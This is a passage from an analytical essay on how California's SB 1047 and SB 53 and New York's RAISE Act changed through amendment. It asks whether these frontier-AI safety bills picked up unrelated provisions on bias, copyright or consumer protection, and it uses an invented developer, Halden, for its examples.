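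California bills begin with a digest by the Legislative Counsel, which describes existing law before it explains what the bill would change. SB 53's digest mentions two parts of existing law that the bill did not change: a requirement for developers to post documentation about their training data, and a state inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems." A search would wrongly count the first as a copyright provision and the second as a bias provision. SB 1047's digest also mentions deepfakes in its description of existing law.

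Other false matches come from a bill's statement of purpose or from minor details:

- SB 53's findings say that policymakers can "protect consumers" and that transparency can advance competition. Findings explain why legislators acted and do not require anything of companies.
- CalCompute is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable." The operative text explains that "equitable innovation" means wider access to computing power, so this is not a rule against biased software.
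- "Consumer rights advocates" appear in SB 53 only as possible members of the group that plans CalCompute.
- The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the word "consumer" because it adjusts dollar amounts for inflation using the California Consumer Price Index.

Searching committee analyses for these provisions is less reliable than searching the bills themselves. For example, the Senate analysis of SB 1047 reproduces, as background, a long passage on algorithmic discrimination from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the bill did not adopt.

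Word searches also miss relevant provisions. In the April text, neither the section on price schedules nor a clause directing the proposed Frontier Model Division to monitor "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models" used the word "consumer," although both dealt with markets rather than catastrophes.

A different error occurs when someone copies a marked-up bill as plain text, because the strikethrough disappears and deleted words look current. The April text of SB 1047, copied this way, gives two definitions of an AI model in a row, the old one and its replacement. CalMatters' copy of the SB 53 digests still includes the sentence requiring audits in the version that removed that requirement.

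A search can find passages worth reading, but a match should count only if the passage requires, forbids or funds something and is still part of the version of the bill being checked.

### Scoring a bill

For each bill, the score records whether provisions on bias, copyright, consumer protection and child safety were in the introduced text, whether an amendment added or removed them, and whether they were in the final text. Consumer protection includes pricing and competition rules. Catastrophic risk needs its own row, because otherwise the score would not show whether other provisions displaced the catastrophic-risk ones. Changes in penalties and duties go in a separate note.

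For a law, the final text is the enacted version. For a vetoed bill it is the enrolled version, and for a stalled bill it is the latest version. A New York chapter amendment counts as another version.

An invented bill might have this record:

| Subject | Introduced | Added | Removed | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bias | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | No | No | No | No |
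| Consumer protection | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child safety | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The bias and consumer provisions are both accretion because legislators added them by amendment, but only the consumer provision lasted. The child-safety provision is bundling because it was there from the beginning. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss the bias provision. This is a serious risk with a bill like SB 1047, which legislators amended ten times before they passed it. Reading only the final text would make the consumer and child-safety provisions look alike.

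There are only seven bills: California's two, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and one each from Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of picking up an unrelated provision, the chance that all seven would avoid one would be 0.8^7, or about 21 percent. At 35 percent per bill, it falls to about 5 percent. Finding no unrelated provisions in any of the seven would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that such bills nearly always pick them up, but weak evidence against the claim that one in five does. The evidence is weaker still because the bills are not independent. New York and Illinois largely followed California, so their legislators may have avoided additions partly by copying a text that had none.

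The other limit is private bargaining, which bill texts do not record. A sponsor may have refused a discrimination rule, persuaded a colleague to put it in a separate bill, or agreed to include it before introducing the bill. Gilbert concedes that judges would have to guess at legislators' preferences, and a reader of bill texts knows even less. These gaps favor the view that safety bills stay narrow, because the score can count provisions added by amendment but not failed attempts to add them.

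## SB 1047: a pricing rule that amendment removed

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The legislature amended it ten times, five in each chamber, before sending it to Governor Newsom, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The amendments changed which models the bill covered, how strict it was and who would enforce it. They also removed a consumer provision, a rule on prices that had been in the bill from the start. None of them added provisions on bias, copyright or children.

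According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate first voted on the bill on May 21, 32 to 1 in favor. The largest of these changes came after that vote.

### What the bill covered at each stage

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered three subjects, but most of it dealt with catastrophic risk. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If it could, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The attorney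 general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

The other two subjects were CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and the rule on prices.

| Text | Subjects | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 (introduced) | Catastrophic risk, prices, CalCompute | |
| March 20 | The same three | Cloud discounts for public bodies and researchers; protection for developers that report honest mistakes |
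| June 20 | The same three | $100 million cost threshold; no more exemption for models judged harmless; audits from 2028; board of five |
| August 19 | Catastrophic risk, CalCompute | No pricing rule or perjury penalty; $10 million fine-tuning threshold; public reporting; board of nine |
| September 3 (enrolled) | Catastrophic risk, CalCompute | No new subject |

The table leaves out several versions of the bill, including those of April 30, May 16 and July 3. Legislators could have added a bias rule in one of these and removed it in the next. But the committee analyses and the sponsors' summary of the August changes mention no such rule, even though they cover much smaller matters, such as the definition of "refrain."

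### The pricing rule

The pricing rule would have required developers and cloud operators to publish a uniform price schedule and barred unlawful discrimination in price or access. Prices had to be uniform only for a given quality and quantity, so volume discounts were still possible. Halden, the invented developer, could have charged less per query for a billion queries than for a million, but it could not have charged a startup more than a large company for the same million.

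The February text contains the whole rule in its own section. Nobody added the rule while the bill was moving through the legislature, so it is an example of bundling. The February bill's digest doesn't mention it, so someone who compared only the first and last digests would find no pricing rule in either and conclude that there had never been one.

The rule's supporters gave economic reasons for it. The press release for the bill, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, lists transparent pricing in a paragraph about keeping California ahead in AI innovation, alongside CalCompute and a council to support open-source AI. Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor most interested in market power, emphasized economic aims more. Its release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public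 cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), presented the bill chiefly as the creation of CalCompute and put "critical safety guardrails" at the end of the subheading.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee also treated the rule as a response to the market. They quoted newspaper figures on the gap between companies and universities. Meta was aiming for 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three. CalCompute would give outsiders their own computing power, and the pricing rule would stop companies that sold computing power from favoring some buyers. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener also listed price transparency among the bill's "pro-consumer, pro-competition aspects."

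The pricing rule changed once before it was removed. The March text added an exception that let cluster operators give free, discounted or preferential access to public entities, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. Under the February text, a university that relied on donated cloud time might have lost it. The exception did not extend to developers selling access to their models or to startups buying computing power for commercial use.

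The pricing rule was still in the bill in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed its own amendments. Wiener removed it in August. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that startups and larger companies had both warned of "unintended consequences of the provision as drafted." Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so his explanation comes from the bill's own side.

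Calvin did not describe the consequences. Judging by the text, startups may have objected to a rule meant to protect them because it threatened their discounts. Cloud companies often attract young firms with free credits or special rates. Under a uniform schedule, a company that gave one startup a discount might have had to offer it to every customer buying the same amount, and the easiest way to comply would have been to stop giving discounts.

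The rule also fit poorly in a law about catastrophes because it shared the bill's penalties. Under the February wording, a developer that had spent $200 million on a model, excluding labor, could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for giving one customer an unpublished discount, though a court might well have imposed much less. Basing the penalty on spending on a model made sense for a company that had released a dangerous one, but much less sense for a company with inconsistent prices, and none for a cloud operator that had never developed a model.

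This episode partly supports the critics of safety bills. As the vote-trading premise predicts, a group with its own concern about market power got a consumer provision into a safety bill, although it did so before the bill had a number. The provision's removal counts against the critics. A sponsoring organization backed the pricing rule and the bill's author had praised it publicly, but an amendment removed it after six months because companies objected. CalCompute, which the same organization wanted, survived. One difference is that the pricing rule would have imposed costs on companies that were lobbying against the bill, while CalCompute would have cost the state money, and only if the legislature later chose to fund it.

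The Frontier Model Division's duty to monitor AI markets had gone earlier. It was missing from the Assembly committee's June text.

### Amendments that narrowed the bill

The June 5 amendment, two weeks after the Senate vote, narrowed the bill the most. Until then, the bill had covered a model if it either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with that many in 2024. The new version dropped the performance test. It covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

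Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. As training methods improve, a developer can match an old model's performance with less computing power, so the first version would have covered more and more models. Under the second, coverage depended mostly on the price of computing power. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, the effective threshold is the roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations that $100 million buys. If the price halves, the threshold doubles to about 2.9 × 10^26.

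Despite Mowshowitz's title, the change only narrowed which models the bill covered and left the duties for the remaining models the same. He expected little practical loss because the most powerful models would soon cost far more than $100 million. He also thought the change should end claims that the bill would burden academics and small businesses.

Legislators revised the bill's treatment of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, three times. The introduced bill treated any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much work someone else had put into it, and developers worried about being held responsible for every modified copy of their models. The June 5 version made whoever modified a model responsible for it if they used more than 25 percent of the original computing power. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations.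 In August, Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million, so anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer.

### Amendments that weakened it

Most of the weakening came in the August package. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported on August 19 that the bill had cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with significant amendments and had to pass by August 31. Calvin's overview describes these changes:

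- Developers would file statements of compliance with the attorney general, no longer under penalty of perjury.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance."
- The bill no longer named deletion or full shutdown of a model among the remedies a court could order.
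- Developers had to record their specific safety tests before releasing a model, not before training it.

The amendment changed the standard to reasonable care, the usual one in negligence law, which means behaving as a reasonable person would. Suppose Halden ran every test its engineers could think of and released its model, and a terrorist then found a way to get weapons instructions from it. Under the old wording, a court would have considered whether Halden's safety protocol had really provided assurance against this. Under the new wording, Halden could defend itself by showing that it had tested as carefully as a sensible developer would. The amended bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

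The limit on penalties was probably the larger concession. Before August, the bill would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a developer that skipped its safety protocol, even if nothing went wrong. Afterward, such a developer might be ordered to comply but would not be fined unless there was harm or an imminent threat. This made the bill less useful for prevention, though its subject stayed the same.

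### Additions on the same subject

The legislature also made the bill stricter in several ways. The Assembly committee's June amendments required outside audits from 2028 and abolished the "limited duty exemption," the name by then for a determination that a model was harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not know a model was harmless before training it. The committee accepted the complaint but responded by making every covered developer assess its risks, the opposite of what the Chamber would have liked. The enrolled bill moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

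The August package also would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and an auditor that knowingly misrepresented something important could face a civil penalty. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts on weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety, which suggests that the legislature did not intend the board to take on bias or copyright.

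One June amendment does support Ball's warning about regulators. From 2027, it let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold of computing power at which a model became subject to the law. The committee's staff acknowledged that this authority, together with the accreditation of auditors, would let the division decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. They defended the authority by pointing out that nobody knew how much computing power would make a model dangerous. A model with a tenth of the threshold's computing power might one day be dangerous, or models at the threshold might prove harmless.

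The enrolled bill kept the power but gave it to the Government Operations Agency, an existing agency with other work, and required the board to approve any change. The cost thresholds also limited the power, because only the legislature could lower them. At Clark's price, any newly trained model costing more than $100 million would already have used more than 10^26 operations, so lowering the computing threshold would not have brought in any new models. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, however, would have cost about $21 million, so the agency could have lowered that threshold to cover models whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $21 million. The agency would therefore have had discretion over a small group of companies, but it could not have used the power to regulate a different harm.

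The catch-all for other grave harms, which was in every version of the bill, is better textual support for Ball. It covered only harms "of comparable severity" to those the bill listed. An official could have argued about what was comparable, but the case for including biased hiring software would have been very weak.

### What supporters and opponents asked for

Most of the bill's early supporters were AI safety organizations and small technology companies. The Senate committee's list for April also includes a district council of ironworkers and Indivisible CA StateStrong, a progressive group. By June, the Latino Community Foundation and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) had joined, and the ironworkers were no longer listed. Neither list includes an artists' organization or a traditional civil-rights group. SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor later, when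 the text was final.

Business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, led the opposition. By June, the opponents also included groups whose members were unlikely to be training frontier models, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

In the letters that committee staff quoted, groups asked for changes to subjects the bill already covered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, made the most detailed requests. It wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, count property damage from weapons of mass destruction, and require independent audits. It also wanted to limit private donations to CalCompute because it feared that regulated companies would end up funding the state's research. The legislature adopted mandatory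 audits but kept the $500 million minimum. Encode Justice, a youth organization and co-sponsor, wrote about testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote about both safety and "leveling the playing field for academics and startups."

Neither the quoted letters nor the committees' own suggestions propose a rule on algorithmic discrimination or copyright. Senate staff recommended clearer definitions, stronger oversight and more transparency for CalCompute.

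This evidence has a gap because the Assembly analysis does not include the amendments sought by two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which registered as "support if amended." Given their usual work, they may have asked for something on privacy or surveillance. If they did, the legislature did not add it to the bill.

The Assembly committee had the best opportunity to add a discrimination rule to SB 1047. Its chair, Bauer-Kahan, had a discrimination bill pending, AB 2930, and Irwin had one on training data, AB 2013. In June the committee rewrote SB 1047 from its definitions to its enforcement agency, and a few paragraphs from AB 2930 would have fitted easily. The committee left them out, and both subjects stayed in their own bills.

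Labor gained two small provisions late in the process, neither of which was in the June text. The enrolled bill included "impacted workforce labor organizations" among those who could plan CalCompute, and it called for recommendations on how the cluster could prioritize the existing public-sector workforce. These are the closest SB 1047 came to gaining an ally's provision by amendment. They do not seem to have been added to win labor's support, since SEIU California had already endorsed the bill by June. They concerned staffing at a state project that might never receive funding, and they placed no duty on any AI company.

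### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill because its requirements did not depend on whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Business groups had been making similar arguments for months. In the spring, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had written that a bill equating size with risk was both too broad and too narrow. By June it was complaining that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications." Colorado had enacted rules on high-risk applications that May, and its statute covered "consequential decisions," which are close to the governor's "critical decisions." In effect, the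 governor was criticizing a catastrophic-risk bill for not regulating high-risk applications as Colorado's law did.

Newsom's veto is a problem for the claim that safety bills fill up with other causes, because he objected that the bill left things out. It also points to a pressure that the critics did not discuss, since Newsom and the trade associations that had fought the bill were the ones who suggested a wider approach. A sponsor who took the veto message literally might have returned the next year with rules on hiring and lending added to the ones on bioweapons, in the hope of a signature, and the governor would have caused that bundling.

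There are reasons not to read the message so literally. Newsom could object to the bill's design, or say it regulated the wrong thing, without wanting legislation on another subject. His next step is better evidence of what he wanted. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and asked it for a framework for regulating frontier models, the subject of the bill he had vetoed.

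## SB 53: growth within the subject of catastrophic risk

Amendments added more to SB 53 than to any other frontier safety bill. When the California Senate passed it in May 2025, it protected whistleblowers and set up planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. By the time Governor Newsom signed it in September, it also required AI companies to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of dangerous incidents. Despite this growth, nearly everything the legislature added concerned catastrophic risk. The one arguable exception is a short list of product facts.

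### The text the Senate passed

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, about three months after the veto of SB 1047. The first text was a placeholder. According to the digests that CalMatters reproduces, it stated the legislature's intent to establish safeguards for frontier models and to "build state capacity for the use of AI," possibly drawing on the findings of the governor's working group.

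This placeholder is a poor baseline for judging what the bill later picked up, because almost any AI program could count as state capacity. The February 27 amendment is a better baseline because it was the first working text, and it already addressed catastrophic harm. It replaced the statement of intent with CalCompute and protection for employees who reported a "critical risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

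Two more Senate amendments changed little. The March amendment provided for CalCompute's planners to disband after submitting their report, and the May amendment barred contracts, as well as company policies, that stopped employees from reporting. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan.

### The governor's working group

The working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They endorsed no bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify," in which companies disclose what they know about risks and outsiders check it.

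The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the recommendations at length in their July analysis:

- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and how they reduce them. The group pointed to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.
- Independent outsiders should assess the risks too, because developers do not fully understand their own technology.
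- Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to.
- Lawmakers should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy.
- Lawmakers should be able to update the thresholds for coverage. Computing power works best as a first filter, and thresholds based on a company's size are generally undesirable.

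Wiener added the main safety duties to the bill on July 8, three weeks after the report came out. Most of these duties follow the report's recommendations, so the bill grew largely because of the governor's own advisers. This is consistent with Wiener having to bargain with the governor after the veto.

Both sides also argued from the report. The bill's sponsors defended it by going through the report's recommendations one by one, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained wherever the bill departed from the report. Supporters of a proposal on hiring software would have had to justify it on other grounds.

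The committee's staff wrote that bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and job losses were already happening, and described widespread harm from malicious actors or loss of control as "more speculative." Members could have cited that passage to support adding provisions on the existing harms, but nothing in the committee's long list of amendments addressed them.

### The July expansion

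The July 8 text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It required these developers to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. They also had to publish their risk assessments with each new model. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, they had to explain why they were releasing it anyway.

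The text also created the incident reporting system, initially run by the attorney general, and banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It left the penalty amount blank.

The committee's amendments, which entered the bill on July 17, specified the penalties and added yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The staff compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. Developers also had to disclose the capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous, and to say whether they could shut down the models they controlled. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have a shutdown capability.

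The committee lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition of harm without adding a new kind of harm. It also exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less. Its staff noted that Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure, so the exemption matched an AI company's idea for limiting the law rather than a provision from a stalled bill.

### What the September amendments cut

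The legislature removed the audits on September 2 and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Three days later it rewrote most of the remaining text. According to the committee's September analysis, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the old maximum applied only to a company that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The maximum for smaller violations rose.

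| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July | Maximum in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Suppose Halden, the invented large developer, published a required document late by mistake. Under the July text, it would have had 30 days to fix a first violation of this kind and then faced a penalty of at most $10,000. The law has no grace period, but it ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably set a low one. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and they asked for 60 days to correct violations. The change from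 the July text arguably made the law stricter on minor lapses, though it weakened the law for the worst conduct.

The final law dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. The July text would have covered freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as well as ordinary staff. The law's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's staff noted that this excludes auditors and red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it misbehave. It would also exclude a Halden salesperson who learned of a hidden danger, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the act.

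The July version of the bill would also have required large developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Under the law, they instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the state keeps the summaries confidential. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the staff warned that the most serious risks might emerge in that period.

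The law requires companies to report fewer incidents than the July text did. If a thief copied Halden's model weights and nobody was hurt, the July text would have given the company 15 days to tell the state. The law requires a report of a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The legislature also dropped a duty to report when a model first reached one of the company's own danger levels.

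By the definitions used here, the higher revenue threshold counts as narrowing and most of the other changes count as weakening. But the September 5 text brought some companies back under the bill. Halden's rival, with an equally large model and revenue of $50 million, would have had the full set of duties on July 8 and none on July 17. Under the September 5 text, it would have been subject to a short release report, incident reporting and the whistleblower rules.

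The Senate had passed the smaller bill unanimously in May, but despite the concessions it accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the smaller bill. Wiener lost votes by adding safety duties, whereas vote trading would predict that he would gain them. He did gain industry support from Anthropic, which endorsed the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

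### Less power for regulators and cities

For two months, SB 53 contained the kind of power Dean Ball had warned about. The July text would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, using measures other than computing power. According to the Senate floor analysis, the Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff in its Consumer Protection Section, at about $2 million a year. Officials who usually dealt with a different kind of harm would therefore have administered the law.

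The July text limited this power to well-resourced companies at the frontier. The attorney general would have had to ask the legislature for a new law to cover smaller ones. Business groups still objected to giving an official so much control over who was covered, and the September amendments removed the power. The Department of Technology now recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules that let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of California's, but it cannot add a new kind of harm.

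The September 5 text also barred cities and counties from enforcing any measure adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not demand a second safety framework from the AI companies based there. It could still pass an ordinance on tenant-screening software, because the ban covers only the subject of the act. This addition to the bill reduces regulation, and the staff listed it among the concessions to opponents.

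### Scoring the additions

The table applies the three tests to what the legislature added after the Senate vote. The February text had few duties, so the answers on companies and triggers use the July bill's main group, developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

| Addition | Same harm? | Same companies? | Same trigger? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol, later "framework" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
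| Risk assessments for new models | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Supporting |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Supporting |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| Outside audits (removed) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Supporting |
| Basic product facts | Barely | Yes | Nearly | Minor disclosure |
| Ban on local rules | No new harm | No | No | Limit on regulation |

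Some of the answers on triggers are imperfect because a company must first train a frontier model and then do something else, such as release it or discover an incident. The audit requirement would also have put duties on auditors, who do not train models. Neither difference extends the bill beyond catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements resembles consumer law, which commonly forbids deceptive claims about products, but it is much narrower. Halden could break it by lying about whether its model helps people make nerve agents, or about whether it had followed its own framework. False claims about the model's other abilities, such as writing poetry, would fall under other laws.

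The best evidence of accretion in SB 53 is the list of product facts that the legislature added on September 5, now in section 22757.12(c)(1) of the Business and Professions Code. With each new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Some of these facts, such as the supported languages, do not help prevent a catastrophe like a biological attack. On a strict reading of the harm test, part of the list is therefore a consumer disclosure, which the February bill did not contain.

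This requirement is very small. Developers can meet it with the technical document they already publish alongside a model, and the civil penalty does not apply to developers below the revenue threshold. The list gives smaller developers an easier alternative to summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the intended uses and restrictions may help outsiders judge how someone could misuse a model. The requirement does not govern how a company prices its product or treats its customers.

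The final text contains no duty on bias or copyright. Its main chapter, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the same code, requires a large developer to follow its published framework, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover topics such as danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, all as they relate to catastrophic risk. The developer can withhold trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it left out and keep the full version for five years.

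Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code contain the whistleblower rules. A large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The act also preserves duties under other laws. Halden must still follow any California rules on discrimination or training data, but SB 53 doesn't add to them.

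Several groups that might have wanted more supported SB 53 anyway. By September its supporters included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other organizations concerned with children, as well as Oakland Privacy, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047. The legislature added no provision on children or privacy for them. The bill also had no discrimination rule when Bauer-Kahan, who had her own AI bills that year, presented it on the Assembly floor.

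### Is CalCompute a rider?

CalCompute is the part of SB 53 that looks least related to catastrophic risk. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code only creates a group of 14 people to plan this computing cluster: four from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labor organizations, and three from public interest groups. They must tell the legislature by January 1, 2027 what the cluster would cost, who should run it, and who should be able to use it. The group then dissolves. The cluster would belong to the University of California if possible, and the university could accept private donations for it.

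None of this happens unless the legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. There was no estimate for running the cluster, but the floor analysis said the cost to the university could be significant.

A critic can make a good case that this section is industrial policy in a safety law. Its goal of helping startups and professors obtain computing power is economic, and it places no duties on AI companies. The legislature could repeal it without affecting any of the safety requirements. The bill's supporters also described it in economic terms, writing in July that it would help create "a healthier innovation ecosystem."

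Wiener's description of the cluster changed over the summer. In July he said it would give startups and researchers the resources to develop large AI systems. By September he was telling the committee that it would research how to deploy such systems safely. The statute mentions "safe" AI but supports the July description better, because the two specific tasks it sets are to foster research and innovation that benefits the public and to expand access to computing power.

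It is harder to call CalCompute a rider, because a rider depends on a stronger bill to pass. CalCompute was in SB 53 more than four months before the safety frameworks, and the Senate passed it with no votes against, so it did not need the safety duties to get through the Senate. At the July hearing, the bill's official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers." The safety duties were not a rider either, since the January placeholder had announced safeguards for frontier models.

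The CalCompute cluster probably helped hold the coalition together. Economic Security California Action, which had wanted the cluster in SB 1047, was again one of three sponsors. The University of California, the likely host, supported the bill. So did the state labor federation and SEIU California, and the labor movement would have three seats on the planning group. These organizations may have had other reasons for their support. The Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute in 2024 but still opposed SB 53.

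CalCompute is therefore an example of bundling, carried over from one bill to the next. It supports the critics' claim that sponsors build support for a bill by accepting an ally's project, but this project costs AI companies nothing and doesn't regulate any other harm.

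## The RAISE Act: replaced largely by California's text

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53, but its final version is an edited copy of that bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and both chambers passed it on June 12. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislators agreed to replace it, and signed the replacement, S 8828, on March 27, 2026. No version regulated bias or copyright. The closest thing to a consumer provision is a short list of product facts, which New York copied from California.

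### Four stages, three texts

The text Hochul signed in December was the one the legislature had passed in June.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Chapter amendment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
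| Harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime by a model acting with limited human intervention | The same, but the model must act with no meaningful human intervention | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through such a weapon, a cyberattack or listed crime, or loss of control |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, ban on unreasonably risky releases, incident reports, yearly audits, whistleblower protection | The same, without audits or whistleblower protection | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, disclosure filings, fees |
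| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, which then contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. It used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by *knowledge distillation*, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. But it had no computing cluster, pricing rule or catch-all for other grave harms. The wording suggests that the sponsors worked from SB 1047. If so, they kept its safety duties and dropped its other subjects.

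Legislators made the first cuts to the bill. The second version that the New York State Senate printed still required audits and protected whistleblowers, but the third did neither. That version dates from June 9, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025), and passed three days later.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and the note by Davis Wright Tremaine both wrongly list yearly audits among the requirements of the law Hochul signed in December, and Cooley makes the same mistake with whistleblower protection. The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains neither. Anyone relying on these summaries would blame the governor for cuts that legislators had made six months earlier.

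The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. The March text required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be foreseeable, and that the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

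The effect on penalties depended on a company's size. At Jack Clark's rough price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training Halden's model would have cost $210 million. The March text would have set its maximum penalties at $10.5 million for a first violation and $31.5 million for later ones, only slightly above the later fixed amounts of $10 million and $30 million. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

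### How the governor's rewrite came about

Bores had tried to settle objections before introducing the bill. He told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that he had first given the leading AI companies two drafts, and that some had commented in detail. Others, including venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

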